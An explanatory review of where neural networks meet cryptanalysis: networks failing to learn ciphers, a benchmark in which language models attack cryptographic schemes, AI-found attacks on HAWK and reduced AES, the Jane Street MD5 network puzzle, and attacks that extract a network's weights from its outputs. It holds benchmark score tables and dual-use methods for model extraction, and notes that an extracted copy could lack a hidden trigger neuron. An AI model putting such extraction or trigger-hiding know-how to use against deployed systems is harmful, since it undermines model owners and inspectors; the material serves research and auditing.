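The simplest way to attack a real cipher with a neural network is to train it on pairs of plaintext and ciphertext under one key so that it can encrypt or decrypt new blocks. Bellini and colleagues found that such methods do not suit modern ciphers at full strength. Mohammed Alani reported in 2012 that networks could decrypt DES after training on about 2¹¹ pairs, but he released no code. Xiao and colleagues could not reproduce his result, and their own networks imitated at most two of DES's 16 rounds.

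Apparent successes often come from something outside the cipher itself. Several groups trained classifiers to recognise which cipher had produced a text. The classifiers did well when each block was encrypted separately, so that equal plaintext blocks gave equal ciphertext blocks and repetition in the message remained visible. They did poorly or close to chance when the encryption of each block also depended on the previous one.

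Jaewoo So reported in 2020 that networks recovered keys for full versions of Speck and Simon, but only when the keys consisted of text characters. Such keys are partly predictable without the ciphertext. For example, every eight-bit ASCII code starts with 0, and letters share further bits. A network can score well on the key bits by learning these patterns. Gerault and colleagues found severe methodological problems in some of the peer-reviewed work that followed Gohr's Speck network.

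Even reduced versions of AES are hard for networks to learn. The 32-bit miniature version was too hard for the network that Benamira and colleagues trained. *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis* (Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2022) estimates the resources needed to imitate just two rounds of AES-128 and notes that no network had ever managed it.

Cryptanalysts who use the cipher's structure get much further. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best attacks take about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. A network trained only on examples therefore fails on a version of the cipher that an attacker who knows its structure can break easily.

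Networks trained as distinguishers, like Gohr's, get some of this knowledge from the researcher who picks the input difference. They do better, but *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports that their success does not extend to full-round ciphers.

### Why parity gives almost no gradient

Networks can compute ciphers and pseudorandom generators. AES can be written out as a network, and *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) proves that a transformer with one layer and one head can compute a linear congruential generator. The paper also constructs a 17-layer transformer that computes the Mersenne Twister, a more elaborate generator, by writing out intermediate steps. Its experiments with the Mersenne Twister report accuracy on the training data, which a model can achieve by memorising. Even when suitable weights exist, gradient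 descent may not find weights that generalise, and parity is the clearest case where it usually fails.

Suppose a network has to learn the parity of an unknown set of bits, chosen from n. Write the correct answer as y = +1 or −1 and the network's output as N. If training minimises the average of (N − y)², the derivative with respect to a single weight is

2 × average of (N × g) − 2 × average of (y × g),

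where g is the rate at which N changes with that weight. The first average doesn't involve y, so it is the same whichever set is correct. Everything the gradient reveals about the set is in the second average, which is the correlation between the parity and g.

If we scale g so that its average square is 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to 1, as with the yes-or-no functions earlier. The average squared correlation is therefore 2⁻ⁿ. For 40 bits, the typical correlation is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. As in linear cryptanalysis, detecting a correlation of size c takes about 1/c² examples, which here means about a trillion. With fewer examples, the network gets almost the same gradient whichever set of bits is correct.

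Each example is a linear equation in XOR arithmetic, and slightly more than 40 of them are normally enough to determine the set by elimination, the same method that would break a cipher without S-boxes. Gradient descent does not find this solution because it uses only averages over the data. Theorists call a learner that uses only averages, accurate to within some tolerance, a statistical-query learner.

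*The subset parity learning problem* extends the conclusion to any network of manageable size trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Taken literally, this is too broad, because someone could design a network whose updates on single examples carry out Gaussian elimination, although ordinary starting weights aren't set up to do this.

The argument is much weaker when the set is known to be small. There are only 91,390 ways to choose four bits from 40, so the same reasoning gives a typical correlation of about 1/300. This fits the earlier finding by Bhattamishra and colleagues that transformers can learn such parities from 30,000 examples.

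The difficulty of learning parities also depends on the inputs being uniformly random. If almost every bit is 0, many examples contain a single 1, and the answer shows whether that bit belongs to the set whose parity is being computed. Researchers have recently used such sparse inputs to learn parities over as many as 100,000 bits, with networks that multiply their inputs instead of adding them.

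The same reasoning applies to any large family of functions that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. An output bit of a good cipher should give such a family, with one function for each key. Proving that some functions cannot be learned efficiently by any method requires stronger assumptions, which come from cryptography.

Yuan and colleagues proved that a learner can find a broad class of traditional distinguishers in less than exponential time. However, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* reports measurements in which the resources needed for learning still grew exponentially with the input size and the number of bits in each part of the pattern.

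Linear congruential generators are easier to learn because partial knowledge improves prediction. A model that has learned only the lowest bit already predicts better than chance, and each further bit improves its score. A permuted generator makes these gains less distinct but does not remove them, which is probably why training stalls at large moduli and why easier examples help. A cipher's designer tries to eliminate such gains, so that a solver who has most of the mechanism right predicts no better than one who has none of it.

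### Language models that read the specification

A network trained on examples of a cipher has to infer everything from data, but a language model can start with the algorithm, as Kerckhoffs assumed an enemy would. It can read the specification, recall published attacks, write programs and test ideas.

CryptanalysisBench measures this ability on 191 schemes, most of them from competitions run by NIST. The model receives the source code and has to submit a program that defeats the scheme. The program is run against fresh secrets, so nobody has to judge the model's reasoning. Practical attacks were already known for 49 of the schemes. Fluri and colleagues knew of no attack on the other 142 that was fast enough to serve as a test, so they also prepared three weakened versions of each. The table gives the share each model broke in at least one of two attempts.

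| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known practical attack | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| No known practical attack, easy version | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Medium version | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Hard version | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

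In the last row, the models together broke 14 schemes at full strength. Ten of the breaks exploited programming errors in the published code, and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only the remaining two schemes had a real flaw in the design. One was SpoC, a scheme from NIST's competition for encryption on small devices, where two models independently found the same way to recover the full key. The other was KINDI, whose published security proof contained an error. Fluri and colleagues believe both flaws were previously unknown.

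The models could have broken some of the schemes by recalling published attacks. To test this, the researchers included AIMer, a signature scheme. An efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training data ended. Four of the six models they tried recovered the secret in at least one setting, but none rediscovered the method that was the main contribution of the human-written paper.

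When models failed, they had usually identified the right weakness but run out of time to turn it into a working program. Many passed the problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished. Trained distinguishers have nearly the opposite problem, since they can work well without their owners knowing which weakness they use.

Anthropic reported two stronger results from Claude Mythos Preview in July 2026. The first is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which had passed two rounds of expert review in a NIST selection process. The model found the attack in about 60 hours of work, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialise in the field. The attack halves the scheme's effective key length. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. According to *From HAWK Withdrawal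 to 7-Round AES* (2026), HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme.

The second result is the attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128. It runs 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, but it still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, so nobody could carry it out. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the HAWK result very meaningful and the AES result a small step. He says the HAWK attack combines well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, without fundamentally new mathematics. Green also expects ciphers like AES to hold up better than public-key schemes such as HAWK, which depend on a few mathematical problems with a convenient structure that someone may yet exploit. Ciphers don't need such structure, and their designers deliberately make them messy.

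The HAWK attack is also easier to check than the AES attack, because it comes with code that recovers keys from a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours. The AES attack needs far too much computation to run, so people have to check it on paper. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct.

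## A hand-built network that computes the MD5 hash

Gradient descent rarely finds weights that compute a modern cipher or hash function, but a person can choose such weights by hand. In February 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published such a network as a puzzle. Solvers had every weight (full white-box access), and there was no noise or secret key. A good solver still needed many days to explain the network, and the explanation alone didn't give him the answer.

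### The puzzle and its versions

On its puzzle page, Jane Street tells a story about a pile of tensors (arrays of numbers) under a burial mound, offers a file to download, and suggests starting with the last two layers. It also gives an example in which the input "vegetable dog" produces the output 0. Almost every other input also produces 0, and solvers had to work out that the task was to find a phrase with a different output.

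The puzzle must have appeared in February 2025, a few weeks before Jane Street's repository for it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Jane Street's later account gives only "last February", but the repository, listed in PromptLayer's *2025-03-10* (2025), is named after a date in March 2025. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, a solver's write-up from May 2026, dates the release to February 2026, a year too late. The repository holds two files, one for Python 3.11 and above and one for earlier versions. The published solutions started from different files and found the same last two layers, so the choice of file doesn't seem to matter.

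*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) describes a network with 2,721 linear layers, each followed by a ReLU. The network takes 55 numbers, one for each character of the input, and fills any unused places with zeros. The number 55 was a clue that the network computes MD5. MD5 works on 64-byte blocks and reserves at least nine bytes for an end marker and the message's length, so 55 characters is the longest message that fits in one block.

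### An equality test in two layers

Jane Street's account follows a university student named Alex, who began by plotting the weights of the last layer. They were all whole numbers, which training almost never produces, so somebody must have chosen them.

The last layer has 48 inputs in three groups of 16, with weights of 1, −2 and 1. The layer before it makes three copies of the same 16 numbers and subtracts a stored value from each, shifted by one from copy to copy. If v is one of the 16 numbers and x is the stored value for that position, the two layers together compute

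ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

| v − x | First term | Second term | Third term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

If v exceeds x by a whole number d, the terms are d − 1, −2d and d + 1, which add up to 0. If v is smaller than x, every term is 0. So for whole numbers the total is 1 when v equals x and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds the totals for all 16 positions and subtracts 15. The final ReLU replaces negative results with 0, so the output is 1 if all 16 positions match and 0 otherwise.

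The network therefore computes a 16-byte number from the input and compares it with a 16-byte number that anyone can read from its biases. Alex had understood the end of the network quite early, but he had no idea how the other layers turned a phrase into 16 bytes.

The equality test also explains why gradients were no help. The test is flat unless v is within 1 of x, and the final ReLU is flat unless the 16 totals add up to more than 15. The gradient is therefore zero for nearly every input, which leaves gradient descent with no direction to follow. Jane Street attributes the problem to the network's logic gates, which it says make the network non-differentiable, but a ReLU network is differentiable almost everywhere.

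A solver could remove the final ReLU, as *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* does, and then most wrong inputs give −15 instead of 0. The output is then the number of matching bytes minus 15, so about 6% of random inputs should score −14 or better. These higher scores don't help find the right input, because the hash function's avalanche effect makes a phrase that happens to match two bytes no better a starting point than one that matches none.

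### From two million nodes to 20,000 variables

Alex spent hours looking for small circuits he could recognise and found none. He then tried to have a solver find the input. ReLUs aren't linear, but he could describe each one with linear conditions plus one extra whole-number variable that records whether its input is negative. This turned the whole network into an integer linear program, a set of linear conditions on whole numbers. The solver ran without finishing.

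He decided to shrink the problem first, using rules that leave the network's output unchanged:

- If a node has a single input with weight 1, it only copies a number, so it can be merged with the node it copies. A ReLU makes no difference here, because the number has already come out of another ReLU and can't be negative.
- If all of a node's incoming weights are positive, its ReLU never has anything to cut off, so the node's inputs can go straight to the next layer.
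- If two nodes in a layer have exactly the same inputs, one of them can do the work of both.

In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the nodes only copied values, probably because each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so any number needed later has to pass through every layer until then. MD5 keeps 512 bits of message and 128 bits of working state, and changes only 32 of those bits in each step. The network's two million nodes over 2,721 layers average about 735 per layer, which roughly fits a design that carries all 640 bits and leaves some room for arithmetic. Residual connections would have made most of the copying unnecessary.

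Repeated merging cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Alex next worked out the largest value each node could reach, layer by layer, and found that many could only be 0 or 1. Because there were so few possible values, he could switch to a SAT solver, a program that takes yes-or-no variables and searches for values that meet a list of conditions. He used one variable for each value each node could take, 200,000 in all. After a day the SAT solver had reduced them to 20,000, but it got no further.

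*Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer* (2022) writes the first 28 of MD5's 64 steps as a SAT problem with 7,471 variables. At the same rate, all 64 steps would take about 17,000, which is close to Alex's 20,000. The two encodings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that he had removed nearly everything the network added to MD5. By that measure his simplification had worked very well, but it left the hash function in a form nobody would recognise, and he was no closer to knowing what the network did.

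### How the layer widths led to MD5

Alex made progress when he stopped analysing the network and thought about its designer. The puzzle presumably had a solution, and the SAT solver would probably have worked on a network with random weights. A designer who wanted to prevent a solution by search would need a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and hash functions are the standard example.

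He asked ChatGPT for common hash functions and compared them with a plot of the layer widths. He saw 32 identical periods of length 48 in the plot, then asked whether any common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. He concluded that roughly all of them do.

That is wrong. Zaikin (2026), in *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256*, gives 64 steps for MD5, 80 for SHA-1 and 64 for SHA-256. The 32 periods could still be real if each covers two MD5 steps, but then the length looks wrong, because 32 periods of 48 layers make only 1,536 layers. The 48 may be a slip for 84, which would give 2,688 layers, almost the entire network, and 42 layers per step. That figure is plausible because an MD5 step adds before and after a rotation, and Jane Street says its circuit for adding two numbers takes about 20 layers.

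The mistake did no harm because Alex tested the idea. He fed a string to the network, computed several hashes of the same string with ordinary programs, and compared them with the activations near the end of the network. Only the MD5 hash matched. Two unrelated 16-byte numbers agree by chance about once in 2¹²⁸ tries, so a single match is overwhelming evidence that the network computes MD5 for that string.

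It is weaker evidence about other strings. Alex knew he had no proof that the network always computes MD5, and it doesn't.

### A bug in the length

When Alex tried inputs longer than 32 characters, the network's output no longer matched the MD5 hash. He suspected that the designers had left this weakness deliberately, and spent two days tracking it down.

Once Alex had a reference algorithm, he could do the reverse engineering he had failed at earlier. He had Gemini write an MD5 program, recorded the values its variables took for a given input, and searched each block of the network for neurons with the same values. Some groups of neurons matched MD5's variables exactly, and others held intermediate results. For a long input, he could then compare the two calculations step by step to find where they diverged. Interpretability researchers do this kind of concept-first search with probes,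 but Alex had a complete list of concepts and could require exact matches.

The fault was in the first seven layers. MD5 appends the message's length in bits, written in bytes that each hold a number from 0 to 255. A 48-character message has 384 bits, and since 384 = 128 + 256, the first two bytes should be 128 and 1. The network put 384 in the first byte and 0 in the second. A later circuit converted that byte to eight bits, starting from the lowest, and produced

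130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.

The total is still right, because 130 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 384, but a bit must be 0 or 1, not 130. Software that stored the length in an actual byte could not have made this error. A neuron can hold any number, so the invalid value passed through the network and disrupted the later steps that used it.

MD5 divides its block into sixteen 32-bit words and uses each in four of the 64 steps, so the faulty length entered the calculation at only a few points. Alex could therefore write a modified MD5 that reproduced the network's behaviour, including the bug. By most standards he now had an excellent explanation. He could name what the neurons held, predict the output for any input, and explain the cases where the network departed from its design. But he still couldn't find the phrase. When he wrote to Jane Street about the bug, he learned it was an accident.

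### Understanding MD5 and inverting it

Inverting a function, or finding an input that gives a chosen output, is a different task from explaining it. MD5 is hard to invert even though each of its steps is easy to follow and undo.

MD5 keeps its working state in four 32-bit registers, A, B, C and D. Each step applies a simple bitwise function to B, C and D, then adds A, one message word M and a published constant K to the result. It rotates that sum and adds B. The new sum then goes into B, the old B into C, the old C into D, and the old D into A.

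This example uses four-bit registers, so sums wrap around at 16. It starts with A = 0011, B = 1010, C = 0110, D = 1100, K = 0101 and M = 0100, and rotates one place to the left. In the first 16 steps, the bitwise function takes a bit from C wherever B has a 1 and from D wherever B has a 0, which gives 0110. Adding A, K and M gives 6 + 3 + 5 + 4 = 18, which wraps around to 2, or 0010. Rotating gives 0100, and adding B gives 1110. The new registers are A = 1100, B = 1110, C = 1010 and D = 0110.

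Anyone who knows M can run this step backwards. The old B, C and D are still in the registers under new names. Subtracting the old B from the new one gives 0100, rotating back gives 0010, and subtracting the other terms (2 − 6 − 5 − 4 = −13, which wraps around to 3) recovers the old A. Someone who knows the registers before and after the step can find M just as easily.

MD5 would be simple to invert if it stopped after 16 steps. Each step would use a different message word, so an attacker could pick the first twelve words freely and use the last four to set the four registers to any values. But from step 17 on, MD5 reuses those words. The words chosen to produce the right registers after step 16 therefore also determine the remaining 48 steps, and the attacker has no freedom left to correct the result.

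Experiments with SAT solvers support this. Zaikin tried to make the last step of a shortened MD5 easier to invert by leaving out one part at a time. Without the message word, the step added almost no difficulty, as expected, because a step with no unknown word can be undone from its output. Leaving out any other part, including the bitwise function, hardly helped. Solvers had inverted 28 steps by 2012, and Zaikin's work made the first progress since then by reaching 29, while Alex's solver had to invert all 64.

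The known mathematical attacks for inverting the full MD5 function are only theoretical. *Finding Preimages in Full MD5 Faster Than Exhaustive Search* (Sasaki and Aoki, 2009) describes one that takes 2¹²³·⁴ steps, about 24 times fewer than the 2¹²⁸ or so needed when trying inputs at random. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves on earlier attacks, but inversion is still impractical. MD5 has a poor reputation because cryptanalysts have been able to construct two messages with the same digest since 2004. That method doesn't help someone match a digest fixed in advance, because it depends on choosing both messages.

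People could find the puzzle's answer only because its creator chose an easy one. Small hints in the puzzle's text and code suggested two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried every pair from a list of the 10,000 most common words, which makes 100 million phrases, a number a computer can check quickly. With a longer list, he found the answer, "bitter lesson", which is the title of an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. The essay argues that general methods backed by computing power outdo methods that rely on human knowledge.

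*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports recovering the phrase in about 1.2 seconds and notes that this never required the layers before the last two. The timing means little because the program started with phrases from Sutton's essay. The point about the layers is mostly right. The last two layers contain the stored digest, and running the rest of the network on a few test strings is enough to identify the hash, so a solver who guessed MD5 on the first day could have skipped all the circuit tracing.

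The same write-up calls "bitter lesson" the only input that passes, which is almost certainly false. Strings of 31 printable characters are short enough to avoid the bug, and there are about 2²⁰⁴ of them but only 2¹²⁸ digests. If MD5 spreads the strings evenly, about 2⁷⁶ of them would make the network output 1. Understanding MD5 is enough to infer that these strings exist, but nobody knows how to find one.

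Alex's success in explaining the network depended just as much on the function being familiar. If Jane Street had invented its own hash, his simplified network would have been tangled in the same way, and he couldn't have identified the function by comparing it with existing programs. He might still have worked it out by tracing the repeated blocks, as he did for the bug, but he would have had no reference to match the neurons against.

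### Ciphers that receive numbers other than bits

The bug showed what can happen when a value that should be 0 or 1 is some other number. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, David Gerault, Anna Hambitzer, Eyal Ronen and Adi Shamir show that such values are also a security problem for ciphers implemented as neural networks. They study networks that contain a cipher and its key, and an attacker who can choose the network's inputs but can't see the weights. A company might use such a network to decrypt inputs or to check that they are authorised.

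Nobody has managed to train a network to compute AES, but Shamir's slides on *Deep Neural Cryptography* show how to build one by hand. XOR takes two neurons:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

When each input is 0 or 1, this gives the same output as the earlier XOR network, but when both inputs are 0.5 it gives 0 instead of 1. For the S-box, the builder can use one neuron for each input byte that should turn a given output bit on. Each of the eight output bits is on for half of the 256 possible bytes, so the S-box takes 8 × 128 = 1,024 neurons.

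A network built from such parts computes AES perfectly on bits. On other inputs, it computes a function that no cryptographer designed or analysed, and its outputs can leak information about the key. Gerault and colleagues found that an attacker who can submit arbitrary real numbers can recover the key of full AES-128 with very little work, and their experiments succeeded every time. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kim, 2026) reached the same conclusion for all three AES key lengths. Neither result shows a weakness in AES itself, because its security claims concern only bits.

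The earlier trigger detector, ReLU(x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 19), outputs 1 only when all 20 bits are 1. Suppose a similar unit responds to a secret pattern of 20 bits instead. Someone who can submit only bits learns almost nothing from each output of 0 and may need about a million attempts to find the pattern. Shamir points out that 20 well-chosen queries are enough if the inputs can be any real numbers.

Gerault and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to surround the cipher with extra layers that push each input towards 0 or 1 and force the output to zero when an input is too close to halfway between them. This adds a fixed number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. They prove that an attacker who sends real-valued queries to the protected network learns nothing about the key beyond what ordinary binary queries would reveal.

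The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the protective layers fail to turn into a bit because of rounding, and used it to recover a round key from the protected AES-128. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, so greater precision doesn't remove the problem. They blocked the attack by first forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1, but nobody has yet proved that the whole construction is secure in the arithmetic real networks use.

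## Recovering a network's weights from its outputs

The attack on AES written as a network recovered a key that someone had deliberately put there. An ordinary network has no key, but its weights are often just as secret. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) calls recovering them "a cryptanalytic problem in disguise", with the weights in place of the key. Its attack adapts differential cryptanalysis and is the clearest published case of a method carried over from ciphers to networks.

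### One neuron and its kink

A neuron that adds 3ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) to a network's output contributes nothing where 2x₁ − x₂ is below 1. Above 1, its contribution rises by 6 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 3 for each unit of x₂. The output therefore has a kink along the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1, where its slopes change by 6 and −3. These changes are in the same ratio as the neuron's weights, 2 and −1. The position of the kink then gives the constant on the same scale.

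Other neurons' slopes cancel out of the change in slope at the kink, much as a round key cancels out when a cryptanalyst XORs two states. Suppose the other neurons contribute slopes of 5 and 2 near the kink. The total slopes are then 5 and 2 on one side and 11 and −1 on the other, so the change is still 6 and −3.

The kink doesn't determine the neuron's scale, but either version below gives a working copy, because 3ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and ReLU(6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3) are equal for every input. The sign is a bigger problem, because a neuron and its mirror image have the same kink. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), the two differ only by the linear term z, which could have come from elsewhere in the network. Trying every combination of signs in a layer of 256 neurons would take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

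Carlini and colleagues extracted a network with 100,480 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, in under an hour. They used about 3 million (2²¹·⁵) queries, or about 30 per parameter, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 2⁻²⁵, about 0.00000003. That network had one hidden layer. The deepest network they extracted had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters.

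The attack assumes that the network uses ReLUs and runs in 64-bit arithmetic, and that the attacker knows its architecture, can submit any real numbers as input, and sees the full numerical output. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that adding noise or returning only the predicted label would easily defeat it. In their slides, they say that query access is enough to extract the parameters, subject to a long list of conditions.

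### Why a cipher resists

Near almost any input x, a ReLU network computes

f(x + δ) = f(x) + Fδ,

where the matrix F stays the same for all small enough changes δ. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, name this as the most important difference between networks and block ciphers. An attacker can shrink δ until no neuron switches on or off. The change then passes through every layer in a fixed way, like a differential trail with probability 1. If the attacker moves to a kink, one neuron switches while the others carry on as before, so its effect stands out.

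The smallest possible difference in a cipher is one flipped bit. In AES, any difference reaches at least 25 S-boxes within four rounds, and each one's response depends on hidden values, so an attacker can't make one S-box react while keeping the rest predictable.

Carlini and colleagues thought it would be very surprising if networks resisted weight recovery. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand attacks that use chosen inputs, and people who train networks are not trying to build in that resistance. Training probably makes networks less resistant, because gradient descent works best on functions whose slopes are informative.

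A ReLU network can still be hard to extract. The protected AES network in the previous section consists of ReLUs, but its outer layers remove most small input changes before they reach the cipher.

### Deeper networks and fewer clues

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, solved the sign problem in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons instead of exponentially. They found all the signs in an image classifier with about 1.2 million parameters in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, but in that experiment they assumed that everything except the signs was already known. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that the existing method for recovering the rest had failed in practice beyond the third layer. Their own attack does the whole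 extraction in polynomial time. On much smaller networks, it recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

An attacker who sees only a label, such as "dog" or "car", can't measure slopes, but the boundary between two labels consists of flat pieces and usually bends where it crosses a neuron's kink. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) used the shape of this boundary to recover 935,370 parameters. However, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the earlier paper's experiments on trained networks used white-box access to find the signs. Ito and colleagues then extracted trained networks from labels alone, and the copies gave the same label as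 the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

A neuron that is always active never produces a kink. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no such neurons in their trained networks. Ito and colleagues did find some in theirs, along with neurons that took exponentially more queries to switch as depth increased. They recover such a neuron's effect from the next layer, and the copied network then matches the original as long as the neuron stays active.

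The 2026 attack leaves out neurons that almost never activate, which have little effect on average. But one of these neurons could be a detector for a rare trigger, like the 20-bit one described earlier, so a copy might agree with the original on nearly every input and still lack the behaviour an inspector most wants to find.

Researchers have also relaxed the assumptions that Carlini and colleagues made in 2020. Carlini and colleagues had considered only the ReLU assumption fundamental, because a smooth function has no kinks. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (2026), Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues extended extraction to several smooth activation functions that are nearly straight outside a narrow region. They could also identify the function when they didn't know it beforehand. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture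 Assumption* (2026) addresses the case where the architecture is unknown.

Numerical precision has been a harder limit to overcome. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic and small or simple networks, so they don't apply to its own 16-bit convolutional models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026) shows that 16-bit arithmetic does not always prevent extraction. Its attack recovered a complete transformer block, with attention, an MLP, normalisation and residual connections. On new inputs, the copy's relative error was at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.8% in the coarsest 16-bit format. For the largest block, the attack used fewer than half as many queries as the block had parameters, although each query returned 256 numbers.

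| Attack | What the attacker sees | Largest network in the main result | What the experiment left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Numerical output | 1 hidden layer of 128 neurons | Deep networks of useful size |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Numerical output | 8 hidden layers of 256 | Recovering anything but signs |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Label | 4 hidden layers, 832 neurons in all | Finding signs without white-box access |
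| Liu and colleagues | Numerical output | 8 hidden layers of 8 | A small share of the weights |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Label | 6 hidden layers of 16 | Neurons that never or almost never activate |
| Zheng and colleagues | Block's output for the last token | 1 transformer block, 1,049,088 parameters | The rest of a language model |

None of this comes close to extracting a commercial language model. Zheng and colleagues used synthetic blocks. They fed each block arbitrary vectors instead of words and read its output directly, and someone querying a chatbot can't do either.

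### How nearly the outputs fix the weights

Even a perfect attack can't recover the original weights exactly, because reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the network's outputs. A layer of 128 neurons has about 10²¹⁵ equivalent orderings, and each neuron can also be rescaled by any positive factor. These symmetries are harmless for interpretability, because a neuron does the same job wherever it is in the layer.

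Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that, under certain conditions, the outputs of a network with smooth sigmoid-type units determine its architecture and its weights up to simple symmetries of this sort. ReLU networks can have additional symmetries. For example, a neuron that is always active acts as a linear step that the next layer could absorb. Carlini and colleagues suspected further symmetries in 2020, when some of their copies matched the original network's outputs almost perfectly but they could not align the two sets of weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that when every layer is at least as wide as the input, a substantial set of weight settings has no hidden symmetries, though its experiments suggest that such symmetries become more common with depth. The title of a 2026 paper, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, suggests a more optimistic answer.

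Attention weights can change in more ways without affecting the network's output. A head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one by a query matrix and the other by a key matrix and comparing the results, so the score depends only on the product of the two matrices. With single numbers in place of matrices, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 give the same score as 1 and 6. The same is true of the matrices that carry information out of the head. In Zheng and colleagues' largest block, which has eight heads of width 32, the weights can be adjusted in 16,384 independent ways without changing any output. They therefore recover the products rather than the separate matrices.

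This is useful to someone who already has the weights. An explanation of one entry in a query matrix may describe only an arbitrary choice of coordinates, whereas the matrix's product with the key matrix affects what the head does. Elhage and colleagues had already analysed attention heads through such products. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) likewise presents its work on extraction as a way to learn which parts of a transformer are determined by its inputs and outputs.

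### One network, many explanations

Extraction recovers a network's weights, which are the starting point for interpretability. An outside auditor could in principle use it to turn query access into white-box access, but would still have to work out what the network does. Even though the outputs almost uniquely determine the weights, more than one explanation can fit those weights.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that might compute XOR alone. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time after they removed the rest of the network. They then assigned logic gates to the neurons in each circuit and found an average of 535.8 assignments per circuit that were consistent with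 the activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms passed every intervention test, in a total of 159 placements.

The two-neuron XOR network shows how this can happen. Its output, h₁ − 2h₂, fits both earlier descriptions: the count of ones minus twice AND, and OR minus AND. The second description treats h₁ as an OR gate that is on whenever h₁ is above 0.

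A researcher can test the two explanations by copying h₁ from a run on 01 into a run on 11. The counting explanation predicts an output of 1 − 2 = −1. The gate explanation predicts that the output will stay at 0, because OR is 1 for both inputs. The network outputs −1, as the counting explanation predicts. But if the researcher checks only whether the output is above 0.5, both explanations predict the result correctly for this swap and for every other swap of h₁ or h₂ between runs.

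This also explains why outputs can determine weights much better than they determine circuits. An extracted copy has to match the original to many digits across a continuous range of inputs, while a circuit only has to match it on one task's inputs, often after rounding. For example, the two XOR networks described earlier give the same outputs for binary inputs, but a single query with both inputs at 0.5 is enough to distinguish them.

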